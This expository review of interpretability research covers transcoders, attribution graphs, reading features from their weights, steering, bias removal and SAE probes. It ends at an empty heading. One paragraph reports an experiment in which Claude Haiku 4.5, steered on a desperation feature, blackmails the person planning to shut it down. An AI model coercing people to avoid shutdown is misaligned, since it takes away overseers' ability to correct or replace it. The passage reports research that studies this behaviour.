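An SAE only has to describe activations, but a transcoder has to imitate a computation, and the same output can come from more than one computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example. The original layer turns each number in a list into its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

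|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random lists recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was copies of one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature for this list. The original layer has no such feature, but the sparsity penalty favours it because one active feature can replace three.

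The new feature gives the right answer on the repeated list, but through the wrong computation. Suppose it computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three places.

| First three inputs | Original layer | Memorised feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |

Lowering one input should change only one output, but here it changes all three. A possible solution is therefore to penalise the transcoder when its outputs respond to small changes in the input differently from the original layer's. In Olah's example, the penalty removed the memorised feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary, and it covers only a single layer.

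Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in a further way, by skipping steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a hand-built model with two MLP layers. The model receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. It does this in two steps:

1. Four neurons in the first layer look for differences. One of them, ReLU(a − b − 1), is 1 if a is +1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise. The other three cover the remaining cases.
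2. One neuron in the second layer adds up the four results, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. It is active only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. It learned first-layer features for whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output, so its circuit goes from the inputs to the answer in one step. The original model needs both steps, since breaking the link between its layers destroys the answer. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers, learned the two-step version.

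The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. A feature that writes to two layers with strength 1 has a combined decoder length of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, while two features that each write to one layer have a total length of 2. Extending an active early feature to another layer therefore adds less to the penalty than activating a new feature there.

It is hard to know how often this happens in language models. Memorising the combinations is easy with only 16 possible inputs, but a language model has far too many inputs for that to work in general. The same research compared graphs of Gemma 2 2B completing a passage from the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs, whereas the cross-layer graph went mostly from the first two layers to the output and looked like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the model's true circuit here, so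 the per-layer transcoders may have added steps that don't exist.

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed the risk. In their Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show. A shorter average path may therefore mean that the CLT has removed needless repetition, or that it has removed real steps.

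### A test on a known circuit

Researchers can use the greater-than task to check CLTs against earlier work on a real language model. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small. It then built an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and examined how the graph's most influential features affected the score of each possible year.

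The graph identified relevant features without the laborious experiments behind the 2023 analysis. Several fire just before larger numbers in ordinary text and promote larger numbers in this task. But the features give a messier picture than the neurons did. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promotes years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another affects the output only when the starting year is 11. Others promote even numbers or multiples of 5, which has no obvious connection to the task.

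Dunefsky and colleagues got cleaner results on almost the same task with a single-layer transcoder. They chose their features using 100 prompts, while Goodfire used one, so CLTs aren't necessarily worse. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might filter out some of the irrelevant features. It also measured each feature's effect on the output in isolation, which may explain why some features seem to do one thing in this task and another in ordinary text.

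### Open tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make attribution graphs of open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a free software library that builds a graph from a single prompt, prunes it, displays it and lets users change features to test their interpretation. The library works with models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source software for finding feature circuits had handled up to about 2 billion. It saves memory by loading the transcoders' decoders from disk only when needed.

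The library doesn't train transcoders, so users need a set for the model they want to study. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues listed per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They listed CLTs only for Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. People who don't want to write code or don't have a suitable computer can use circuit-tracer on the Neuronpedia website. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has released a separate library called Attribute, which supports CLTs.

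Other designs may eventually replace transcoders. In July 2025, Anthropic introduced *sparse mixtures of linear transforms* as another approach to the same problem. Lindsey and colleagues suggest limiting how many layers a CLT feature can write to, mainly to reduce the computing resources a CLT needs. This limit might also make it harder for a CLT to skip steps.

The software automates the calculations, but people still have to label the features, decide which ones belong together and test the result. Hanna and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs from many prompts into one account of how a model performs a task.

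## What do a feature's connections reveal that its activations do not?

Most labels in an attribution graph come from the text on which a feature fires. Its connections offer separate evidence about what it does, and researchers used this kind of evidence years before they had SAEs for language models. In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 really detect curves. Four of them concern which images make the neurons fire. The other three concern the circuit:

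1. The weights leading into a curve detector amount to a method for detecting curves, and nothing in them suggested a second cause of firing.
2. Later neurons use the curve detectors in the way one would expect for circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
3. The researchers built their own curve-detecting circuit, setting every weight by hand according to their understanding of the original. The handmade neurons behaved much like the real ones.

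A collection of images only shows how a neuron responds to those images, while the weights determine its response to every possible image. Rebuilding the circuit by hand tests whether the explanation is complete enough to work. If detecting curves were only part of what the neurons do, the handmade ones would have behaved differently. Olah and colleagues still can't rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare stimulus of another kind, because they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

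The circuit matters even more for complicated features, because it can show whether a neuron detects an object or only its textures. Sceptics have suggested that many apparent object detectors respond only to textures, and photographs may not settle the question. Those that excite a dog-head neuron would look much the same whether it needed a properly arranged head or only fur, eyes and a snout in any arrangement. InceptionV1's connections show that the arrangement matters. The network keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads over three layers, each inhibiting the other, and then combines them in neurons that respond to both. Some of the neurons detect a head joined to a neck, and their weights make them respond to the head only on the correct side.

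Example texts can mislead in the same way. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features of Claude 3.5 Haiku from examples alone, they mistook the "_6 + _9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5, because of the text that came next in the examples. They caught the mistake because they had plotted the feature's activity on every sum in their test, a complete check that few other behaviours allow.

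### Two features for "green"

In May 2026, three researchers at Anthropic reported a case where the usual descriptions of two features don't explain their different effects. They asked a Claude model for the colour of grass, in one word, and examined two cross-layer transcoder features that fired on the same token of the prompt. Both features fire on text about the colour green, mostly in computer code, and nearly all the tokens they directly make more likely are versions of "green". Suppressing the first didn't change the answer, but suppressing the second changed it from "Green" to "Red".

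The features that each one feeds explain the difference. The first connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that programmers use for colours, including some that predict the next digits of a code. The second connects to features for naming colours in various languages, including one that promotes the word "green".

If this reading is right, the first feature should matter when the answer is a hex code. To test this, the researchers asked for the hex value of green. Suppressing the first feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

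They found a similar pattern when they asked for the colour of a sapphire. Three features looked as though they might be about blue, but their connections suggested that one was about colours in general, another was about the red-green-blue system, and only the third was about the word "blue". Only suppressing the third changed the answer, which became "red".

To see whether this works more generally, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing exactly one feature changed the model's behaviour on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates by how likely they were to be that feature, and scored each ranking as

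(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Information given for each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it favours | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus the later features it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating text alone, Opus did little better than guessing. Its score corresponds to an average rank of 2.4 in a group of four, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The connections helped more than the favoured tokens did, but the improvement was modest, and the best score corresponds to an average rank of about 2.1. Opus ranked every group several times in different orders, but there were only ten groups, and the researchers asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

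The method was also applied to features related to desperation, in a test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the person responsible. Only one candidate feature connected to features for acting on desperation, as opposed to discussing it. Strengthening that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 blackmail the person, while strengthening any of the others had no effect.

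### Reading a feature from its weights

The Anthropic researchers used connections to supplement activating text, but researchers can also start from the weights and use no text. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for a feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. They took the dot product of the feature's encoder weights with the embedding (the list of numbers with which a token enters the model) of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably detects Polish and similar European surnames.

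Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, extended this approach to cover how a feature affects the rest of the model. They argue that activating text only shows what tends to accompany a feature, and so can't establish what would change without it. For an SAE feature with encoder weights e and decoder direction d, they calculate four things:

| Calculation | What it measures |
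|---|---|
| e · (embedding of a token) | Whether the token tends to switch the feature on |
| norm(d) · (output weights of a token) | Whether the feature makes the token more likely |
| norm(d) × (query weights of a head in the next layer) | How the feature changes what its own position attends to |
| norm(d) × (key weights of a head in the next layer) | How the feature changes the attention its position attracts |

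Here "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before the next component reads the residual stream.

Liu and Deng counted a feature as *semantic* if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met these criteria. The share was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The percentages depend on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the thresholds.

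In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, almost none of the early features passed when judged by the tokens they promote, but more than half did in the final layer. When features were judged by the tokens that activate them, the share that passed started very high and was negligible after the first third of the model. The early features therefore seem to recognise tokens and the late ones to predict them. Gemma 2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to score the output, so the two measures give similar curves. Llama uses separate matrices, so the measures can distinguish recognising tokens from predicting them.

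To check the output scores, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features in each of the layers they tested, using the prompt that activated each feature most. They measured the change in the model's score for the feature's top token and compared it with the effect of ablating a non-semantic feature of similar strength at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the comparison features.

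This is good evidence that the scores predict real effects, though the test was fairly easy to pass. The residual stream carries a feature's direction straight to the output, so removing a direction that points towards a token will lower that token's score unless later layers compensate. The ablation also can't test the input side, because it only removes what a feature writes.

The attention calculations reveal features that strongly affect where the next layer's heads attend but match no recognisable group of tokens, so activating text is unlikely to show their role. Ablating features that appeared to specialise in directing their own position's attention changed that attention far more than ablating comparison features did, with median ratios from 43 to 2,161. In Gemma 2, the number of attention specialists rose and fell every two layers, in step with the model's alternation between attending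 to nearby tokens and attending to the whole text. Llama 3.1, which doesn't alternate this way, showed no such pattern.

Weights are less informative about features that depend on context, so *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses them to guess which tokens activate a feature, then tests the guesses. Its method, WeightLens, lists the tokens that a transcoder feature's weights favour and adds tokens from the labels of the earlier features that feed it most strongly. It then runs the model on each token and keeps only those that activate the feature.

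A second method, CircuitLens, identifies the context that makes a feature fire. For example, one Gemma feature fires on references to things the text has already mentioned. It can fire on almost any word, so a list of those words doesn't help explain it. CircuitLens traces the feature's input back through the attention heads and highlights the earlier mention as well as the word where the feature fires. It also groups a feature's examples by the heads and earlier features that contributed to the firing, which can separate two causes even when the difference isn't obvious from the texts.

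### Large weights that do nothing

*Interference* complicates reading connections from the weights. The unwanted connections between three features in two neurons were a small example, and the same thing happens when millions of features share one residual stream. Two features that never fire together can still have a large virtual weight between them, and although that weight has no effect on real text, it looks just like one that does.

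When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the connected features had no clear relation to games. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, say that avoiding this problem was the main reason for studying attribution graphs, which include only the features active on one prompt. In their toy models, two networks trained from different random starts matched in the weights that served a purpose but not in the interference weights.

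Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make the model's predictions worse. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN", other parts of the computation outweigh this connection and the model correctly predicts "E".

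Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so filtering weights by size doesn't separate the two. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were the useful ones. But a feature that fires on line breaks in code had only a weak direct connection from the line-break token. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, and input arriving through attention mostly cancelled them. Attention to nearby code switches the feature on, while strong negative weights stop it from firing on other kinds of blank space. Someone who read only the largest positive weights would have concluded that the feature detects positions.

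### Weighting connections by use

One remedy is to take into account how often two features are active together. The Anthropic study of similar-looking features ranked connections by a score of this kind, which Ameisen and colleagues call *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA). For an earlier feature i and a later feature j,

TWERA = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

where V is the virtual weight, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations, and E is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of the earlier feature, with each token counted in proportion to how strongly the later feature fires on it.

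Suppose four features connect to the same later feature:

| Earlier feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, never active with the later feature | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Q, active at 1 whenever the later feature fires | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| R, active at 30 whenever the later feature fires | 0.02 | 30 | 0.6 |
| S, which always switches the later feature off | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

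TWERA correctly removes P, whose large weight never matters. However, it ranks R first even though R's virtual weight is tiny. It also gives S the same score as P, although S has a strong effect on the later feature.

Both problems occur in practice. Ameisen and colleagues found many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values, so the score does more than filter out interference. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people and things inhibit the "can't answer" features. If the suppression is complete, the two never fire together and their connection disappears from the ranking. TWERA also leaves out connections that pass through attention heads, and it can change with the text used to calculate the averages.

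The reliance on co-activation makes the ranking experiment harder to interpret. Opus may have done better because it learned what each candidate feeds, or because it learned which features tend to fire alongside that candidate. None of the four conditions provided co-activation data without the virtual weights, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Another remedy is to study a narrower set of inputs. Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features active on addition problems, and most of the connections between those features then made sense. For example, features for answers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features.

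Turner and colleagues instead estimated how much each connection changes the model's output. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. But writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs turns the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, so roughly 100 million remained after the removal. In a random sample of all the virtual weights, almost half helped the model on average. Better filtering is therefore unlikely to make even this tiny model readable as a whole, and Turner and colleagues think researchers will need a different set of units.

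### Does a feature have a meaning of its own?

The "green" features raise a question philosophers have long asked about words. Atomists hold that each word could keep its meaning whatever the others meant, while holists hold that a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) argues that language models fit a form of holism, because they represent each word by its position relative to other words, with similar meanings close together.

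SAEs seem to challenge this. If an activation is a sum of features, then perhaps the meaning of "king" is a sum of *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and its distance from "queen" is only a consequence of those features. Grindrod replies with an analogy. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, and we could rebuild words by combining them, but a column of ink isn't part of a word's meaning. Likewise, an SAE's ability to rebuild activations doesn't show that its features are parts of meanings.

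Grindrod acknowledges that the analogy is limited, since many learned features mean something to a reader and strips of paper don't. But the features don't look like basic components of meaning. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, one SAE mainly uses four features, and the one for forms of "grow" already covers most of the meaning. Larger dictionaries have even more specific features.

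An SAE gives us a list of separately labelled features without stating how they relate to each other, which Grindrod considers closer to atomism. Grindrod's alternative is to treat features like words, as points in a network of similar meanings. This works only if features are countable. There is always another direction between any two directions, but we wouldn't expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between *salt* and *air conditioning*.

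The connections in Grindrod's network, however, represent similarity, whereas those in a circuit are causal. The two "green" features would probably be close neighbours in a network based on similarity of meaning, since they fire on similar text and favour similar tokens. Only their causal connections showed that one helps the model write hex codes and the other helps it name colours.

The examples suggest that activating text is often enough to identify a feature's subject, such as green, while a few of its strongest effective connections help to identify what the feature does. Its meaning does not depend on all of its connections. If it did, nobody could label one feature without first understanding every other, and separating the features would have gained us little.

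### Is the reasoning circular?

Researchers use labelled features to explain circuits, and they use circuits to correct the labels. A wrong label and a wrong explanation of a circuit could therefore support each other. This can happen even when the explanation looks tidy, as with the cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step in a hand-built model.

Part of the answer is that a feature's connections eventually lead back to the tokens of the prompt and forward to the scores for the next token, neither of which needs interpreting. The surname feature got its label from its direct connections to tokens, without relying on any other feature's label. Labels for features in the middle of a large model are less secure, because many other uncertain labels may lie between those features and the tokens or the scores.

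Interventions provide evidence that isn't circular. In the hex-code experiment, for example, the researchers used the feature's connections to choose a new prompt, and the result could have proved them wrong. The first feature's lack of effect on the grass question is just as important, because if suppressing any feature for green changed every answer about green, the experiments would not have distinguished the two interpretations.

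Some interventions are less demanding. Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features at once, and they try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect. They describe the resulting validation as very coarse. An attribution graph predicts the effect of each feature at each layer on every later feature, and most of these much more precise predictions remain untested.

Researchers can also label a feature from its connections alone, then use the text that activates it as a held-out test of the label. Dunefsky and colleagues took a similar approach in their "blind case studies", interpreting transcoder features without looking at specific examples. Golimblevskaia and colleagues build a similar check into WeightLens by running the model on the tokens that the weights suggest. The ranking experiment was also a held-out test, since Opus had to predict the results of interventions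 it had not seen. Its best score was only 0.355, so the combined descriptions are still far from allowing reliable prediction.

All of these tests share the weakness of using the same dictionary throughout. If a learned feature merges two of the model's own features, its activating text, its connections and the effects of suppressing it will all reflect the mixture, and they may be perfectly consistent with each other. The strongest checks therefore avoid the dictionary. For example, Kissane and colleagues used learned features to form their guess about the word "and", but tested it by patching ordinary attention outputs, and the handmade curve detectors needed no dictionary.

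## What can be changed in a model once its features and circuits are known?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers changed a feature to find out what it does. They can use the same interventions for practical purposes, such as making a model discuss a chosen subject or removing a bias from a classifier. They may pick a feature because its label matches what they want to change, or because of its place in a circuit.

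### Turning up a single feature

The best-known example of the first approach dates from 2024, when Templeton and colleagues *clamped* features of Claude 3 Sonnet, meaning that they held a feature at a fixed value whatever the input. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the calculation:

1. Run the SAE on the activation x and record the error ε.
2. Change the chosen feature's activation from f to the target value α, and leave the other features alone.
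3. Decode the result and add ε back.

Because the decoder only adds up directions, the three steps amount to

new activation = x + (α − f)v

where v is the feature's direction. With a target of 10, clamping adds 10v at a token where the feature is inactive and 7v where its activation is already 3. Whatever the SAE missed stays as it was.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. Clamping a transit infrastructure feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have.

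Changing a feature for errors in computer code gave more varied results. Raising it on correct code made the model invent an error message. Lowering it on faulty code made the model predict what the code would have produced without the bug. In one case the model rewrote the code correctly, although this depended on small details of the prompt.

These were fair tests of the labels because the researchers had labelled the features from text where those features fire, then changed them in text where they don't. But in the bridge experiment, they set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside its normal range. The result shows that the direction can control what Claude talks about, but it is weaker evidence of how Claude uses the feature in an ordinary conversation.

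### Replacing a step in the middle

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) chose features by their place in an attribution graph. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas and then its capital, as a person probably would, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

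The graph showed the two-step route, alongside some shortcut reasoning:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals.
3. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together activate features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues first suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

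They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

If the experiment had instead strengthened the features that promote "Sacramento", the model would probably have said "Sacramento" regardless of how it normally finds capitals. That would only have shown that those features control the output. California is neither in the prompt nor the answer. To get from California to Sacramento, the rest of the model has to combine the state with the request for a capital, which is the step that the graph predicts. If the model had relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state would have made no difference.

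The suppression experiments show that separate features determine whether the answer is a capital, which makes it less likely that the California features simply favour any Californian word. Swapping in other places also worked, although places that weren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

A circuit can also show where to make a change. When Claude is asked to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before Claude writes the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated one for "green", trying the change at one token after another. The change affected the last word of the line only when they made it at the line break. Someone who knew the features but not their place in the circuit could easily have tried the change at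 the wrong token and concluded that the features had no effect.

The researchers chose these examples from their successes. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, as in the ablation tests of attribution graphs described earlier, so Lindsey and colleagues put the most weight on changes in the model's answer.

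### Removing a bias without labels for it

SHIFT, the editing technique that Marks and colleagues built on their feature circuits, stops a classifier from relying on information it shouldn't use, even when nothing in the training data shows that it shouldn't.

A classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses, using Pythia-70M's activations on short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that used only gender would have got every training example right.

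SHIFT works as follows:

1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy. There were 67.
2. Have a person look at each one and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still removed.

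They tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, "worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups. "Gender" is how often its answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means no relationship.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
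| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT came within three percentage points of a classifier that had learned from balanced data, which Marks and colleagues call the oracle.

The neuron version did much worse, despite the advantage of using labels that SHIFT is meant to do without. Marks and colleagues had planned to judge neurons by hand as well, but they could interpret almost none of them, so they used the gender labels in the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons. When they picked 55 features the same way, the worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, lower than when they judged features by hand.

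This is good evidence that separated features can make an edit possible, but it comes from one small model and two professions, and gender is easy for a person to recognise. It is weaker evidence for the value of circuits, because SHIFT uses a circuit's list of important features and ignores the connections between them.

### How well does steering compare with asking?

None of these experiments shows whether editing features is the best way to change a model. Prompting can be simpler. For example, a user can just ask a chatbot to mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

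*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, it used 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE features. The model answered ordinary instructions while each method was used to steer it towards including the concept. Another language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while a zero on any of them gives 0. A method therefore scores poorly if it inserts the concept but ruins the rest of the answer.

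Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it (random guessing gives 0.5).

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
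| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Difference in means, one of the simplest steering methods, takes the average activation on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as the steering direction. It did moderately better than the SAE, winning 58.7% of comparisons with ties counted as half a win. Prompting did far better than both.

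Choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection, although a classifier that only counted words did about as well (0.914). Choosing features this way did not improve steering. The feature that best detects a concept may not be the one that makes the model express it, as with the two "green" features in the previous section.

The labels may be part of the problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels they used tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract meanings. Jørgensen and Hansen followed this up by matching features to tags, such as "baseball", that users put on Stack Exchange posts. They looked for features that fire on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag and on few tokens in other posts, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each. On several of the forums they studied, steering Gemma-2-9B with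 these features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting remained better.

The LoRA score isn't directly comparable, because it was measured on AxBench's concepts rather than the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting did better on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, which suggests that the tags were easier. The method also keeps only tags that have a good match in the dictionary, whereas someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept has to use it even if the match is poor. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, and expect it to be more useful for checking what features mean than in products.

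### Detecting a concept in activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict some property of the text. For example, probes could monitor a chatbot for dangerous requests with little compute. If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a probe built on a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead than one built on raw activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on sparse autoencoder features with five standard types of classifier trained on the raw activations of Gemma-2-9B. The comparison covered 113 datasets, with tasks such as spotting front-page headlines and recognising the names of basketball players. Each probe used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes.

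Anyone who tries enough SAE probes will find one that happens to win, so a fair comparison must choose the probe before testing it. Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who trains every available probe, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then uses it on new data. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the results. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than without SAE probes.

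SAE probes didn't help when training examples were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. Two further tests covered errors in the training labels and new data that differed from the training data. Validation data would be misleading in these cases, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, which again did better on average.

A feature for the phrase "living room" detected it almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of the texts, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase at all.

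An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that combine information from the whole prompt, and Kantamneni and colleagues could get a similar result. Their original SAE probes, which used only the last token, beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Taking each feature's highest value across the prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines were still using only the last token. When the baselines could combine tokens too, the figure dropped to 8.7%. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, apparent gains for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked for a stronger baseline.

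### Google DeepMind changes direction

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reached a similar conclusion in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). They trained probes to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful, then tested the probes on datasets and jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards) that weren't in the training data. They also added harmless requests that look harmful, such as one for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

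An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC above 0.999 even on the new data. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data well. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on new datasets and jailbreaks. The team had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

SAEs lose information, which is part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on new data. The information an SAE drops may therefore seem unimportant until the data changes. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't give a good sparse probe.

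These results were one reason the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team also cited similar findings by other groups and the lack of convincing cases where SAEs beat simpler methods. Smith and colleagues speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. They expected SAEs and related methods such as transcoders to be useful in places but unlikely to transform interpretability soon. The team did not give up on SAEs entirely and has since released Gemma Scope 2.

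### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that these tests use SAEs for the wrong job. In each test, the researcher names the concept in advance, and so could instead collect examples of it and train a probe, or prompt the model for it. An SAE can produce a list of concepts that the researcher hasn't thought of, which neither of those methods can do.

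For instance, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can use an SAE to get thousands of candidate concepts, then check which of them predict clicks. The answer might be a familiar concept, such as surprise. Peng and colleagues call such a concept "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher couldn't have named it as the answer beforehand.

SHIFT fits this description, since it needed no gender labels. So does the one clear success Smith and colleagues report. While preparing their data, they found that a feature for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They fixed the data, which probably helped the linear probe as well, so their comparison slightly understates the SAE's contribution.

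Simpler methods can make some of these discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find that AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended in a full stop, while human texts often ended in a space. They then took an ordinary probe trained on the same dataset and ran it over a large collection of other text. Its highest-scoring tokens were punctuation marks, which revealed the same flaw. The SAE's remaining advantage is that it can list separately several causes that a single probe mixes together.

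An SAE's list of concepts may also be very incomplete. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial data made from known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but there is evidence of gaps there too. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

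Peng and colleagues' argument therefore holds up best as a claim about generating hypotheses. Finding an unexpected feature gives a researcher something to test, but failing to find a feature for a concept is poor evidence that the model lacks that concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's better steering results don't extend the argument, because their method starts from labelled data, which an SAE is supposed to make unnecessary.

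### Features in model audits

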